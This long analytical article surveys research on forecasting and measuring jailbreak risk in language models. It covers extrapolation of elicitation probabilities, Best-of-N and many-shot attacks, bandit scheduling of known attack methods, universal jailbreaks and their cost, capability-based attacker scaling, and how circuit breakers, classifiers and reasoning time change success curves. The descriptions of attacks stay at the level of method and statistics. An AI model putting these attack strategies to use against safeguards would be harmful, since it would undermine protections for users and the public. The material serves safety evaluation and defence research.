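Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one input in n reaches, which is roughly the highest value to expect among n inputs. A test on m inputs can measure Q(n) only up to about n = m. To go further, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

With natural logarithms, a p of one in a million gives a score of −2.6, one in 10,000 gives −2.2 and one half gives 0.4. Every score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so extrapolating the score can't forecast a probability outside that range.

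The method then borrows from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three types. If it approaches the type called Gumbel, Jones and colleagues argue, the share S of inputs scoring above ψ falls exponentially for high scores, so its logarithm is a straight line:

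log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is negative. They fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. They expect the Gumbel type by analogy with model training, where the logarithm of the error falls steadily as computation grows, but they present this as intuition rather than proof.

A straight tail is also a stronger assumption than a Gumbel limit. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, note that the tail of a normal distribution is curved on this plot, even though the largest of many normal samples also approaches a Gumbel distribution.

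The forecast follows from the line. Write ψ(n) for the score that one input in n exceeds. At that score S = 1/n, so

−log n = aψ(n) + b

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues print log n − b in the last line, which appears to be a sign error, since it doesn't follow from the line before. Schwarzer and Niekum give the version with the plus sign. Converting the score back to a probability gives

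−log Q(n) = e^(b/a) n^(1/a)

Because a is negative, this is a falling power law in the number of inputs. It has the same form as the curve Hughes and colleagues fitted, with the highest elicitation probability in place of the success rate.

As a made-up example, suppose one input in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. The line through these two points has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5, so −log Q(n) shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in the number of inputs.

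| Number of inputs n | −log Q(n) | Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

A tester who drew one response to each of the first 1,000 inputs would almost certainly see only refusals. Yet the line predicts that 100,000 inputs will include one that works about once in 60 tries. The example also shows the misprint, since the formula with log n − b gives 99% at n = 1,000, where the measured value is 0.01%. The published forecasts had average absolute errors below two percentage points, so the experiments can't have used the printed version.

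### Nineteen substances

Jones and colleagues asked about ten chemical and nine biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 inputs for each substance, and the researchers removed inputs that already contained a keyword from the answer. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

In most of the work, the target behaviour was one fixed sentence containing harmful information. The model assigns a probability to each successive word, so a tester can calculate the probability of the whole sentence in a single pass, without generating anything. This makes very small probabilities measurable. But the calculation ignores every other wording of the same information, so the result is a stand-in for the chance of a harmful answer.

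The tests used 100 to 1,000 inputs to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Using 1,000 inputs instead of 100 cut the average error by about 0.7 powers of ten. The paper reports that 86% of forecasts from 900 inputs to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

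As a baseline, Jones and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. They call this log-normal because it makes −log p log-normal, whereas in Biroli's model p itself is log-normal. The baseline's average error was 2.4 powers of ten, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. Most inputs are far from dangerous, and a distribution fitted to all of them evidently describes the top few poorly.

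The baseline did even worse at forecasting how many inputs would exceed a given danger level. Its average error was 3.7 powers of ten, compared with about 0.8 for the line. For this test, the researchers measured the probability of the keyword alone, given the start of the sentence, instead of the full sentence's probability, which is lower.

They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output when each input gets one response. If the inputs are n attempts at the same request, this is the success probability at budget n. Forecasts made with the line from 1,000 inputs were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

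### Sampling responses instead of reading probabilities

A smaller experiment came closer to ordinary jailbreak testing. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 inputs, or 500 responses per input where successes were very rare, and counted the share that contained the keyword. They kept only substances for which every input in a first batch of 100 had an elicitation probability below 0.5.

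The average error for the worst input was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. (The paper gives the average absolute error as 0.172 in one place and 0.12 in another.) Assuming that the worst input in the test would remain the worst gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3. When the highest probability was below 0.5 in the test but above 0.5 in the larger set, the forecast exceeded 0.5 three-quarters of the time.

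This error is much smaller than in the main experiment, but the task was also easier. With 100 responses per input, the lowest measurable probability above zero is 1%, so the ten highest scores came from inputs that had already worked at least once. The forecast therefore had to cover at most a factor of 100, from 1% to 100%, whereas full sentences can have probabilities many powers of ten below 1%.

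Sampling also removes most of the method's efficiency advantage. A test of 1,000 inputs with 100 responses each takes 100,000 responses, enough to try each of 10,000 inputs ten times. The method is efficient mainly when the tester can read output probabilities, which developers can do for their own models but outsiders usually can't.

### Choosing between two attacking models

Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide how to spend a fixed testing budget. A tester could generate inputs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they assumed to be 10 to 100 times cheaper. After seeing 100 to 1,000 inputs from each, the tester had to forecast which model would find the more dangerous input for the same money.

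The forecast picked the right model in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the more frequent winner. It was right 79% of the time when the two models' actual results differed by more than a factor of 100. Many of the other choices hardly mattered, because both models would have found similarly dangerous inputs.

Some of the mistakes may share a cause. The forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further they extrapolated. Because the same money buys more inputs from Haiku, its forecast always had to extrapolate further, so this bias would have favoured Haiku.

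### How much ten scores can tell

Schwarzer and Niekum trace such an upward bias to the fitting procedure. The method assumes that a new input exceeds the highest of m test scores with probability 1/(m + 1). This is correct on average, but the line is fitted to the logarithm of the probability, and the average of that logarithm is lower than the logarithm of 1/(m + 1). The line therefore rises too quickly. Regressing the logarithms on the scores, rather than the scores on the logarithms, adds to the bias. On a perfectly straight tail, a hundredfold extrapolation from ten scores gives, on average, the value expected for 4.6 times the target number of inputs. This may explain why fewer than half of the original forecasts were too low. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove the bias.

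No correction removes the noise. Even on a perfectly straight tail, the most precise unbiased estimate of the slope from ten scores has a standard error of about a third. In the made-up example, changing the slope by that much in either direction moves the forecast for 100,000 inputs from 1.7% to 0.5% or 4.4%, and the forecast for a billion inputs from 45% to 16% or 70%. Jones and colleagues write that forecasts for billions of inputs need only slightly more extrapolation on logarithmic axes, but going from 1,000 inputs to a billion spans six powers of ten, and their experiments covered at most three.

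Ten scores also can't show whether the tail is straight. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, studied the tail index, which is zero for an exponential tail, positive for a heavier one and negative for one with an upper limit. In a pilot with 100 extreme scores for output toxicity, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28. With 15 times as many prompts, the difference was 0.009. By Zhou's formula, reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 1,570 extreme scores per condition.

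Jones and colleagues set the index to zero in advance instead of estimating it, which is why they can manage with ten scores. Zhou's results give this choice some indirect support, since the toxicity scores of four models had indices between −0.18 and zero after a different logarithmic rescaling.

### Cheaper estimates of the same probability

Later work replaces the fixed sentence with a judge's verdict on whole responses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample from an altered copy of the model that refuses less often, then weight each harmful response by how likely the original model was to write it relative to the altered copy. This technique, importance sampling, matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. It could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 responses, but it requires access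 to the model's weights.

Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each. Although the rewording wasn't meant to make the requests more effective, it often changed the elicitation probability by several powers of ten. For one request to the open model Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5 in a trillion to 0.15%. The lower figure was not checked directly, because the comparison with plain sampling left out inputs that never succeeded in 10,000 tries.

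They also accurately predicted the highest elicitation probability among unseen inputs. However, they used 30% of the rewrites to predict the other 70%, so the unseen set was little more than twice as large as the set they predicted from. Because the split was random, rewrites of the same request would also have landed in both sets.

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri took HarmBench requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused all 100 times and tried to predict which would succeed at least once in 100,000 tries. They blended the model's word probabilities with those of a version modified to stop refusing. As the blend moved towards the original model, the logarithm of the success rate fell roughly in a straight line, which they extended to estimate the original model's success rate.

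The method separated the two groups as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many responses. The test measured how well the method ranks requests, which is easier than getting each probability right. Pernice and Aranguri caution that the straight line is an empirical pattern that may fail elsewhere. They also suggest that the scaling Jones and colleagues found may reflect the mix of inputs more than the model's behaviour on any single input.

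Testers without access to weights or probabilities have fewer options. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, find inputs that pass a mild threshold, search near them for inputs that pass a stricter one, and multiply the conditional probabilities of passing each one. They tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations, but for excessively long output rather than jailbreaks. The method needs intermediate thresholds, which are easy to set for length. A jailbreak version would need a graded score instead of a judge that only labels responses as harmful or not.

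### Inputs that the test never included

All forecasts of this kind assume that the later inputs come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Even when they do, a small test can miss a rare but dangerous kind of input. Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case with a model told to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the inputs were adversarial texts optimized against the model. A test of 44 inputs usually contained none of them, while a later set of 891 usually contained at least one. Results on the ordinary inputs did not show how well the adversarial ones would work, and the forecasts were typically off by about 1.8 powers of ten.

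The researchers also tried prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The score was the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for all eleven models. At the later set size where each model's forecast did worst, it was too low by a factor of 5 to 246, depending on the model. In a separate analysis of a similar score with a tenfold extrapolation, the average forecast was too low when made from 1,000 prompts but too high when made from 25,000.

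Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that its tail is easier to forecast. In the password test, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. Their first attempts on the WildChat prompts left the models replying mostly in asterisks. A gentler version kept the replies normal and cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. They warn that this training might lower a model's risk score without making the model safer, and suggest checking it with measurements not used in training.

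Another approach is to make the test inputs more realistic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes previewing a new model's behaviour in realistic conversations. This reduces the mismatch between tests and ordinary use, but Eshra and colleagues note that it is less precise when the behaviour is very rare.

Neither approach covers attackers who change their inputs in response to the model, a case Jones and colleagues leave to later work. Even a milder mismatch, between the inputs tested and the inputs being forecast, made the password forecasts much less accurate. When Schwarzer and Niekum tested only the least effective family of inputs and forecast the results for the others, the typical error for the original model rose from about 1.8 to 3.7 powers of ten.

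## Attackers who learn, and effort measured in other units

A curve fitted to one attack gives a lower limit on what an attacker with the same budget can achieve, because the attacker can use that attack or a better one. The forecasts described so far assume a fixed attack method, so each request's probability of success per attempt, p, stays constant. Attackers can instead use earlier results to raise p, change methods, or find one input that works on many requests.

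Even slow learning makes a large difference. Suppose p starts at 0.0001 on some request and rises by 0.00001 after each failure as the attacker learns. The attacker then has a 5.8% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts, compared with 1.0% without learning. Within 1,000 attempts, the chances are 99.4% and 9.5%. A tester who stopped at 100 attempts would probably see no success in either case, and so couldn't tell the two attackers apart.

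### Combining two attacks

Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 randomly altered copies of each request to jailbreak Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 74% of requests. When they added a long prefix of examples in which a model complies with harmful requests, they reached the same success rate with 274 attempts per request. They call this a 28-fold improvement, although these two figures give a ratio of about 22.

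This would not have been expected from the separate results. The prefix alone succeeded on 6.3% of the requests, and the line fitted earlier through two points gives about 51% for altered copies alone after 274 attempts. If the two methods had worked independently, using both would have succeeded on about 54%. With text, the combination also raised the final success rate by about 12 percentage points on GPT-4o, 20 on Sonnet and 27 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. With audio, it reduced the number of attempts needed on the Gemini models more than 200-fold on average.

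The prefix reduced the number of attempts needed on Sonnet, but it may have increased the total amount of text. It contained a hundred examples, each with a request and an answer, so every prompt was probably at least a hundred times as long as a bare request. If so, 274 prompts with the prefix contain more text than 6,000 without it, and an attacker who pays for input by length may pay more despite making fewer attempts.

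### Learning which method works

Many attack methods are public, so an attacker may only need to find out which of them works on a particular model. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler who must learn by playing which slot machine pays best. Their program picks a method for each request, records whether it succeeds, and gradually uses the more successful methods more often.

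Researchers tested 70 jailbreak methods on 15 open-weight models. Trying every method on all 9,036 training requests would take more than 630,000 attempts per model, while the basic bandit method makes one attempt per request. Its success rate on new requests, averaged over the models, was as high as 97%. The models always chose their most likely next word, so the successes didn't come from random sampling. The attacker succeeded by applying what it learned from earlier requests to later ones, which the formula for independent attempts doesn't account for.

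An attacker who knows how well each method has worked elsewhere can try the methods in order of their past success rates. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) describes tests of this approach with a library of 30 methods and at most five attempts per request. The attacker succeeded on 36% of requests to GPT-5.2 on the first attempt, 69% within three and 77% within five. By comparison, He and colleagues succeeded on an average of 7.0% of requests with up to 20 altered copies on three closed models, including GPT-5. The requests and judges differ, but probably not by enough to explain such a large gap.

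Extrapolating from those five attempts would make little sense, because the attacker tries the most promising methods first and runs out of methods after 30 attempts. The ranking can also go out of date. When the researchers put a filter in front of GPT-5.2, past success rates became a worse guide to which methods would work. Letting a language model match methods to requests then raised the success rate within five attempts by 9 percentage points.

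### Defences that held against fixed attacks

Developers often test their defences on a fixed collection of known attacks, or with a general search method not tailored to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences using attacks tuned to each one. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Many of these tests involved prompt injection rather than jailbreaking.

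Best-of-N, which sends altered copies of each request, broke 52% of HarmBench requests after 10,000 attempts on a Llama model defended by circuit breaking. Nasr and colleagues reached 100% on HarmBench against the same defence, using an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning so that it improved with feedback on its earlier tries. The two teams may have used different versions of the defended model and different judges. Even so, the developer could have learned very little about the second attack from a forecast based on the first.

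The attacker's knowledge also mattered. An automated search succeeded against MELON, a prompt-injection defence, 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. In a competition with more than 500 participants, human attackers collectively succeeded in every scenario of a subset, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of the same scenarios.

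Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, so they gave their attackers ample computing power and did not measure how success grew with it. Their results refute several claims of robustness but don't provide a new curve to replace the old ones.

### One input for many requests

ASR@N treats every request as a separate search. An attacker who finds a *universal jailbreak*, an input that works on many requests, needs only one search. Suppose that trying altered copies of a request takes 2,000 attempts on average to succeed, while finding a universal jailbreak takes 50,000 attempts, after which it works the first time on every request. Separate searches then take fewer attempts for ten requests (20,000 against 50,010) but far more for a thousand (2 million against 51,000).

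Testing many requests averages out luck when the requests break separately. But one successful search for a universal input breaks nearly all of them at once, so testing more requests adds little information about how likely the search is to succeed.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, searched for such inputs by combining 67 building blocks, most adapted from public sources. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced attacker. They counted an input as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the test requests in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The table gives their results from June and July 2026.

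| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-chosen | Cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | lower limit only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | lower limit only |

The expert's inputs were universal 12 times as often as random ones on Grok 4.5 and 26 times as often on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The threat from a given number of attempts therefore depends greatly on who chooses them.

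The 75% threshold largely prevents false positives from building up over many attempts. The automated judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless responses, a rate too low to push a useless input past 75%. Missed successes are a greater concern, because the judge missed 23.6% of genuine jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology. If it missed a third of every input's successes, a biology jailbreak that worked every time would score 67% and not count as universal. The zeros for biology are therefore weaker evidence than they appear.

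### More capable attackers

When the attacker is a language model, success also depends on how capable that model is. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. They first removed the attackers' tendency to refuse, then ran four attack methods on 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 attempts per request. For each pair, they kept the success rate of the best method.

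They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. To compare two scores, they converted each score s to its *logit*, log(s/(1 − s)), and subtracted the target's from the attacker's. With the success rate converted in the same way, a straight line fitted most targets well. The median line, over all targets except four early Llama models, was

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

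Converting this back to a success rate gives an S-shaped curve. An attacker scoring 60% on MMLU-Pro should break about 65% of requests on a target scoring 40%, 31% on an equally capable target and 8% on a target scoring 80%. If a new attacker scoring 80% becomes available, the success rate on that last target rises from 8% to 31%, so a safety test can go out of date even though the target hasn't changed.

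Panfilov and colleagues use the line to forecast that human attackers will become less effective as models surpass them. This forecast is the weakest part of the paper. They represent a person by a single MMLU-Pro score of 89.8% and assume that the four automated methods are typical of human attacks. They acknowledge that people, unlike the tested methods, carry new tricks from one request to the next. The four Llama models were also far more robust than their capability implied, so safety training can outweigh the trend. Stronger attack methods moved the curve and made it steeper.

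The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, however, found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models (R² = 0.097). It compared scores on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, with the success rates of human attackers in a public competition. The institute attributes robustness mostly to the effort companies put into their defences. More capable models are often newer and may have had more safety training, so the S-shaped curve could partly reflect that effort too.

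### Attempts, operations and dollars

The amount of work in one "attempt" can vary greatly between methods. Nasr and colleagues note that a standard run of GCG, the automated search mentioned earlier, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each. That is 256,000 queries to produce one short piece of text, which the attacker may then send only once.

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) therefore measure effort in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic a computer performs. They ran three attacks for up to ten steps on each HarmBench request. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B.

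| Attack | Success within ten steps | Operations per request to reach 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Search using the model's internals (GCG) | 73% | 400 trillion |
| Rewriting by an attacker model | 97% | 39 trillion |
| Ready-made templates | 94% | 23 trillion |

When every attack was given ten steps, the one that needed the most computation to reach 50% used about 17 times as much as the one that needed the least, and it ended with a lower success rate. Increasing the target model's size from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised the computation GCG needed 20-fold, but raised the computation for template attacks less than threefold.

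The absolute figures are doubtful. By the paper's own formula, a single verdict from its 8-billion-parameter judge should take about 30 trillion operations, more than the total reported for templates. The ratio between attacks could change considerably depending on whether the count includes the judge.

Counting operations also leaves out work already done. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) acknowledges that a list of ready-made jailbreaks would count as an attack with zero operations. Better methods can also raise the success rate within a fixed computation budget. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed new attack algorithms that reached up to 80% success on questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, against at most 50% for existing algorithms with the same budget. That budget did not include the computation used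 to design the new algorithms.

The slope of a survival curve also depends on whether the graph shows the attacker's budget or the average effort used. An attacker stops working on a request once an attempt succeeds, so average effort grows more slowly than the budget. If survival falls as N^(−b), where N is the budget, the average number of attempts grows roughly as N^(1−b), and survival plotted against that average has an exponent of b/(1 − b), or 0.43 when b = 0.3. Under the made-up power law from the first section, an attacker with a budget of 10,000 attempts per request makes only about 720 on average. Ehghaghi and colleagues plot average effort, so their slopes can't be compared directly with those of the Best-of-N curves.

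Effort is easier to interpret when it is measured in money. *TRACE* (2026) defines the cost per successful jailbreak as the average spend per request divided by the success rate. Hughes and colleagues report that making up to 100 attempts per request on GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on half of the requests. The $9 apparently covers all 159 requests, which works out to about 11 cents per successful jailbreak.

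This average doesn't show how quickly the cost rises. The published success rates imply that each additional request broken between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts took roughly 9,500 attempts, more than 70 times as many as each one broken in the first hundred. At the same price per attempt, each one cost about $8. The requests still unbroken at 10,000 attempts would cost more, if the attack could break them at all.

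Researchers disagree about whether making a model expensive to attack counts as security. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that it could protect a model as effectively as lowering the attacks' success rate, because real attackers have limited budgets. Nasr and colleagues don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day. They accept security based on computational difficulty only when an attack would need more computation than current technology can provide, as in cryptography. Universal jailbreaks favour this stricter view, because once one attacker has paid to find one, everyone else can use it until the provider blocks it.

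### Expert hours

The time skilled people spend on a jailbreak reflects ingenuity that a count of attempts misses. The UK AI Security Institute reports finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. For questions about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one system using a publicly known weakness. Another system, released six months later, required a new jailbreak and took more than seven hours. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that jailbreaking took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

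These times are hard to turn into a forecast because the 10-minute and seven-hour figures appear to come from one search each. If an expert had a constant chance of success per hour, two searches against equally strong systems would differ in length by a factor of 42 or more about 5% of the time. The second system also required a new jailbreak, which is separate evidence that it was stronger, but the figure of "about 40 times" is very imprecise.

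Anthropic collected far more hours in a public programme that paid people for breaking its defences. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that no one found a universal jailbreak for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by separate models that screen for harmful content, in an estimated 4,720 hours of attempts. It gives a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours and notes that the estimate may be too high because participants reported their own hours. The rule of three, applied to the central estimate, gives an upper limit of about one universal jailbreak per 1,600 hours.

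That limit assumes that every hour has the same chance of success, regardless of who is working or what they have already learned. But a hundred people who each spend 47 hours may all try the same failed approaches, while one person with 4,700 hours can learn from each failure. A team of specialists may also be much faster than the average participant.

The hours also depend on how success is defined. The original programme used ten target questions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later programme with eight, in which an answer had to earn at least half the score of an unguarded model's answer. An attacker who needs only one of those questions answered could succeed in far fewer hours.

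### Whether any of these units gives a regular curve

Researchers have fitted regular curves to some of these measures, but none that covers a change of method.

| Measure of effort | Curve fitted | Attacks covered |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Power law or log-normal model | One fixed attack at a time |
| Examples of compliance in a prompt | Power law | One method |
| Computing operations | Exponential approach to a ceiling | Four types, fitted separately |
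| Capability gap | S-shaped curve | Best of four methods, up to 25 attempts |
| Money | None | Random combinations of known methods |
| Expert hours | None | Whatever the experts tried |

The power law in the second row comes from earlier work that Panfilov and colleagues cite. The curve for computing operations comes from *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, which also finds that methods based on rewriting prompts usually achieve more per operation than numerical optimization. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* covers both attack and defence computation, but mainly for text classifiers, so it doesn't give a curve for harmful answers.

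The ceiling in the third row doesn't necessarily contradict the power law in the first. If every attempt takes the same number of operations, the total is just the number of attempts times a constant, so changing the unit can't change the shape of the curve. The difference must come from the attacks, the range of budgets, the way of scoring success or the choice of formula. A ceiling, like the plateaus described earlier, can also disappear when the attacker changes method. Ehghaghi and colleagues used text optimized on a small Qwen model against a larger one, and success levelled off at 15%. Ready-made templates succeeded on 86% of the requests against a smaller model from the same family as that target.

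*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a single score for success and effort that gives a successful attack less credit the more steps it takes. The score separates quick successes from slow ones, but it can be the same for a model that breaks rarely and quickly as for one that breaks often and slowly. The size of the discount is also a choice, and it may not match what an attempt is worth to a real attacker.

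### What "safe up to budget B" must specify

A claim that a model is safe up to budget B has no clear meaning until the tester states:

- the unit of B, whether it applies to each request or to the whole campaign, and whether it includes the cost of developing the attack;
- the methods tested, who or what ran them, what the attacker knew about the defences, and whether the attacker could learn from earlier results;
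- what counts as success, including the requests, the judge, and whether one input has to work on many requests;
- the highest chance of success that the tester would still call safe, and the confidence behind that limit;
- the exact model, settings and safeguards, and the date of the test.

*AI Security Leaderboard* reports that in the week of July 13, 2026, none of 1,000 random combinations of known methods worked against Claude Fable 5 on more than 75% of the test requests in any of the five fields, according to an automated judge. If the judge missed no successes, the rule of three implies with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of such combinations would exceed 75% in any field. There are more than 100 million possible combinations, so this limit still allows for about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses because running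 them across the whole test would have cost too much, but they note that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models.

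## How defences and usage limits change the curve

A defence that performs well in a short test may only make the attacker take longer. If it divides every request's per-attempt success probability, p, by ten, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same result, and the curve keeps its shape but moves to larger budgets. Such a defence on Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have cut the Best-of-N success rate after 10,000 attempts from 78% to about 63%, the rate the attack reached after 1,000 attempts without the defence.

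On logarithmic axes, moving a straight line to the right also moves it up, so for a power law, delaying the attack and lowering success at every budget can be the same effect. To flatten the curve, a defence has to reduce p by a larger factor on hard requests than on easy ones. To stop the rise completely, it has to reduce p to zero on some requests.

### Circuit breakers and Cygnet

Hughes and colleagues attacked two defended versions of Llama 3. The first used circuit breaking, which trains a model to disrupt its internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. The attack succeeded on 52% of requests within 10,000 attempts, compared with 94% on undefended Llama. The second was Cygnet, a commercial system from Gray Swan that combines circuit breaking with undisclosed defences. The attack succeeded on 67% of requests to Cygnet, but only after the researchers had tuned the system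 prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. Because of that extra step, the two success rates don't show which defence is stronger.

Circuit breaking seems to have raised the number of attempts needed to break half the requests roughly a thousandfold, from fewer than ten to nearly 10,000. The lower figure is inferred from a later study, in which He and colleagues attacked undefended Llama 3.1 8B with altered copies of each request and broke 43.5% of requests within five attempts. The estimate is rough because the two studies used different judges and requests.

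It is less clear whether the slope changed. When they announced their paper, Hughes and colleagues wrote that circuit breaking had changed the exponent "a bit". By contrast, they wrote, training a model against many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a prompt with examples of compliance, had moved the curve without changing its slope. But the undefended Llama curve has the false plateau described earlier, so its slope is a poor baseline.

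The difficulty rankings are better evidence. A defence that divided every p by the same factor would not change the order of difficulty. But the circuit-breaking model's ranking correlates only weakly with the other models' rankings, as mentioned earlier, which suggests that the defence helped much more on some requests than on others. Chance and the many requests tied for last place could also have weakened the correlations.

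A defence that the attacker can switch off doesn't change the curve. Hughes and colleagues turned off the optional safety filter in Google's Gemini interface because a real attacker would do the same.

### Filters on requests and answers

Hughes and colleagues expected classifiers that screen requests and answers to change the slope significantly. An attempt then has to get past both the model and the classifier. If the classifier misses the same share of otherwise successful attempts on every request, it only delays the attack. If it is also strictest on the requests that the model resists best, it flattens the curve. For example, if an attempt gets past the model with probability p and the chance of passing the classifier is proportional to p, the combined chance of success is proportional to p², which halves the exponent. If the exponent drops from 0.3 to 0.15, a tenfold increase in attempts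 breaks only 29% of the remaining requests instead of half.

*Constitutional Classifiers* reports jailbreak success rates against Anthropic's filters for a random sample of prompts from the company's red-teaming programme. An answer counted as a success if it was at least half as detailed as one from a model without safety training.

| System | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | 16% |
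| Model with safety training | 14% |
| With a filter on requests added | 2% |
| With filters on requests and answers | 0.5% |

Even the model without safety training rarely gave a sufficiently detailed answer, so most of these prompts were poor attacks. The two filters together cut the success rate by a factor of 28. If the filters reduced every p by that factor, the line fitted earlier to Claude 3.5 Sonnet would fall from 78% to about 54% at 10,000 attempts. A single success rate per system isn't enough to tell whether they reduced every p equally. In the test described earlier, LlamaGuard produced a flat curve only while the attacker kept sending the same text.

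### Why uneven difficulty can help the defender

Biroli separates these effects by describing each request's difficulty as a barrier, −ln p. Raising every barrier by 2.3 divides every p by ten, which only delays the curve. Increasing the spread of the barriers changes the slope.

Biroli argues that a wide spread of barriers protects better against attackers with large budgets than the same high barrier for every request, because after N attempts only requests with barriers near log N or above still matter. A wide spread puts more requests in that range, but it also leaves others with very low barriers. The next table shows the share of requests still unbroken on two made-up models. On both, a typical request has p = 0.01 and barriers follow a normal distribution.

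| Budget N | Narrow spread (0.5) | Wide spread (2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | 94.4% |
| 10 | 89% | 77% |
| 100 | 37% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 1.1% |

After ten attempts per request, the attacker has broken about twice as many requests on the model with the wide spread as on the other. After a thousand, that model still resists one request in nine, while the other resists almost none. Anyone worried about attackers who make many attempts would therefore choose the wrong model if they tested only ten attempts per request.

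Safety training appears to widen the spread of barriers across requests as well as raise the average, as in the earlier fits for Qwen2.5-7B. However, the calculation treats all requests as equally important. A wide spread is useful if the highest barriers block requests for information about weapons and the lowest block requests for insults, and harmful if the order is reversed.

### More time to reason

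*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether letting OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini write a longer chain of thought before answering protects them from attacks. On tasks with an unambiguous right answer, such as arithmetic problems containing a misleading message, the success rate of most attacks fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer.

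With harmful requests, by contrast, an automated attacker that learned from its failures usually succeeded within a few of its 25 allowed attempts, no matter how long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the grading. They say the attacker often removed the harmful intent from a request, and the model then gave general information that its policy allowed but the grader counted as a violation.

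They also had forty people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The group collected 20 successful jailbreaks at each level.

| Reasoning level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of jailbreaks found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest level roughly doubled the average number of attempts needed. If every attempt at a given level had the same chance of success, the 95% range for this ratio would be about 1.1 to 3.8. This looks like a modest delay, but these averages can't show whether the curve's slope changed.

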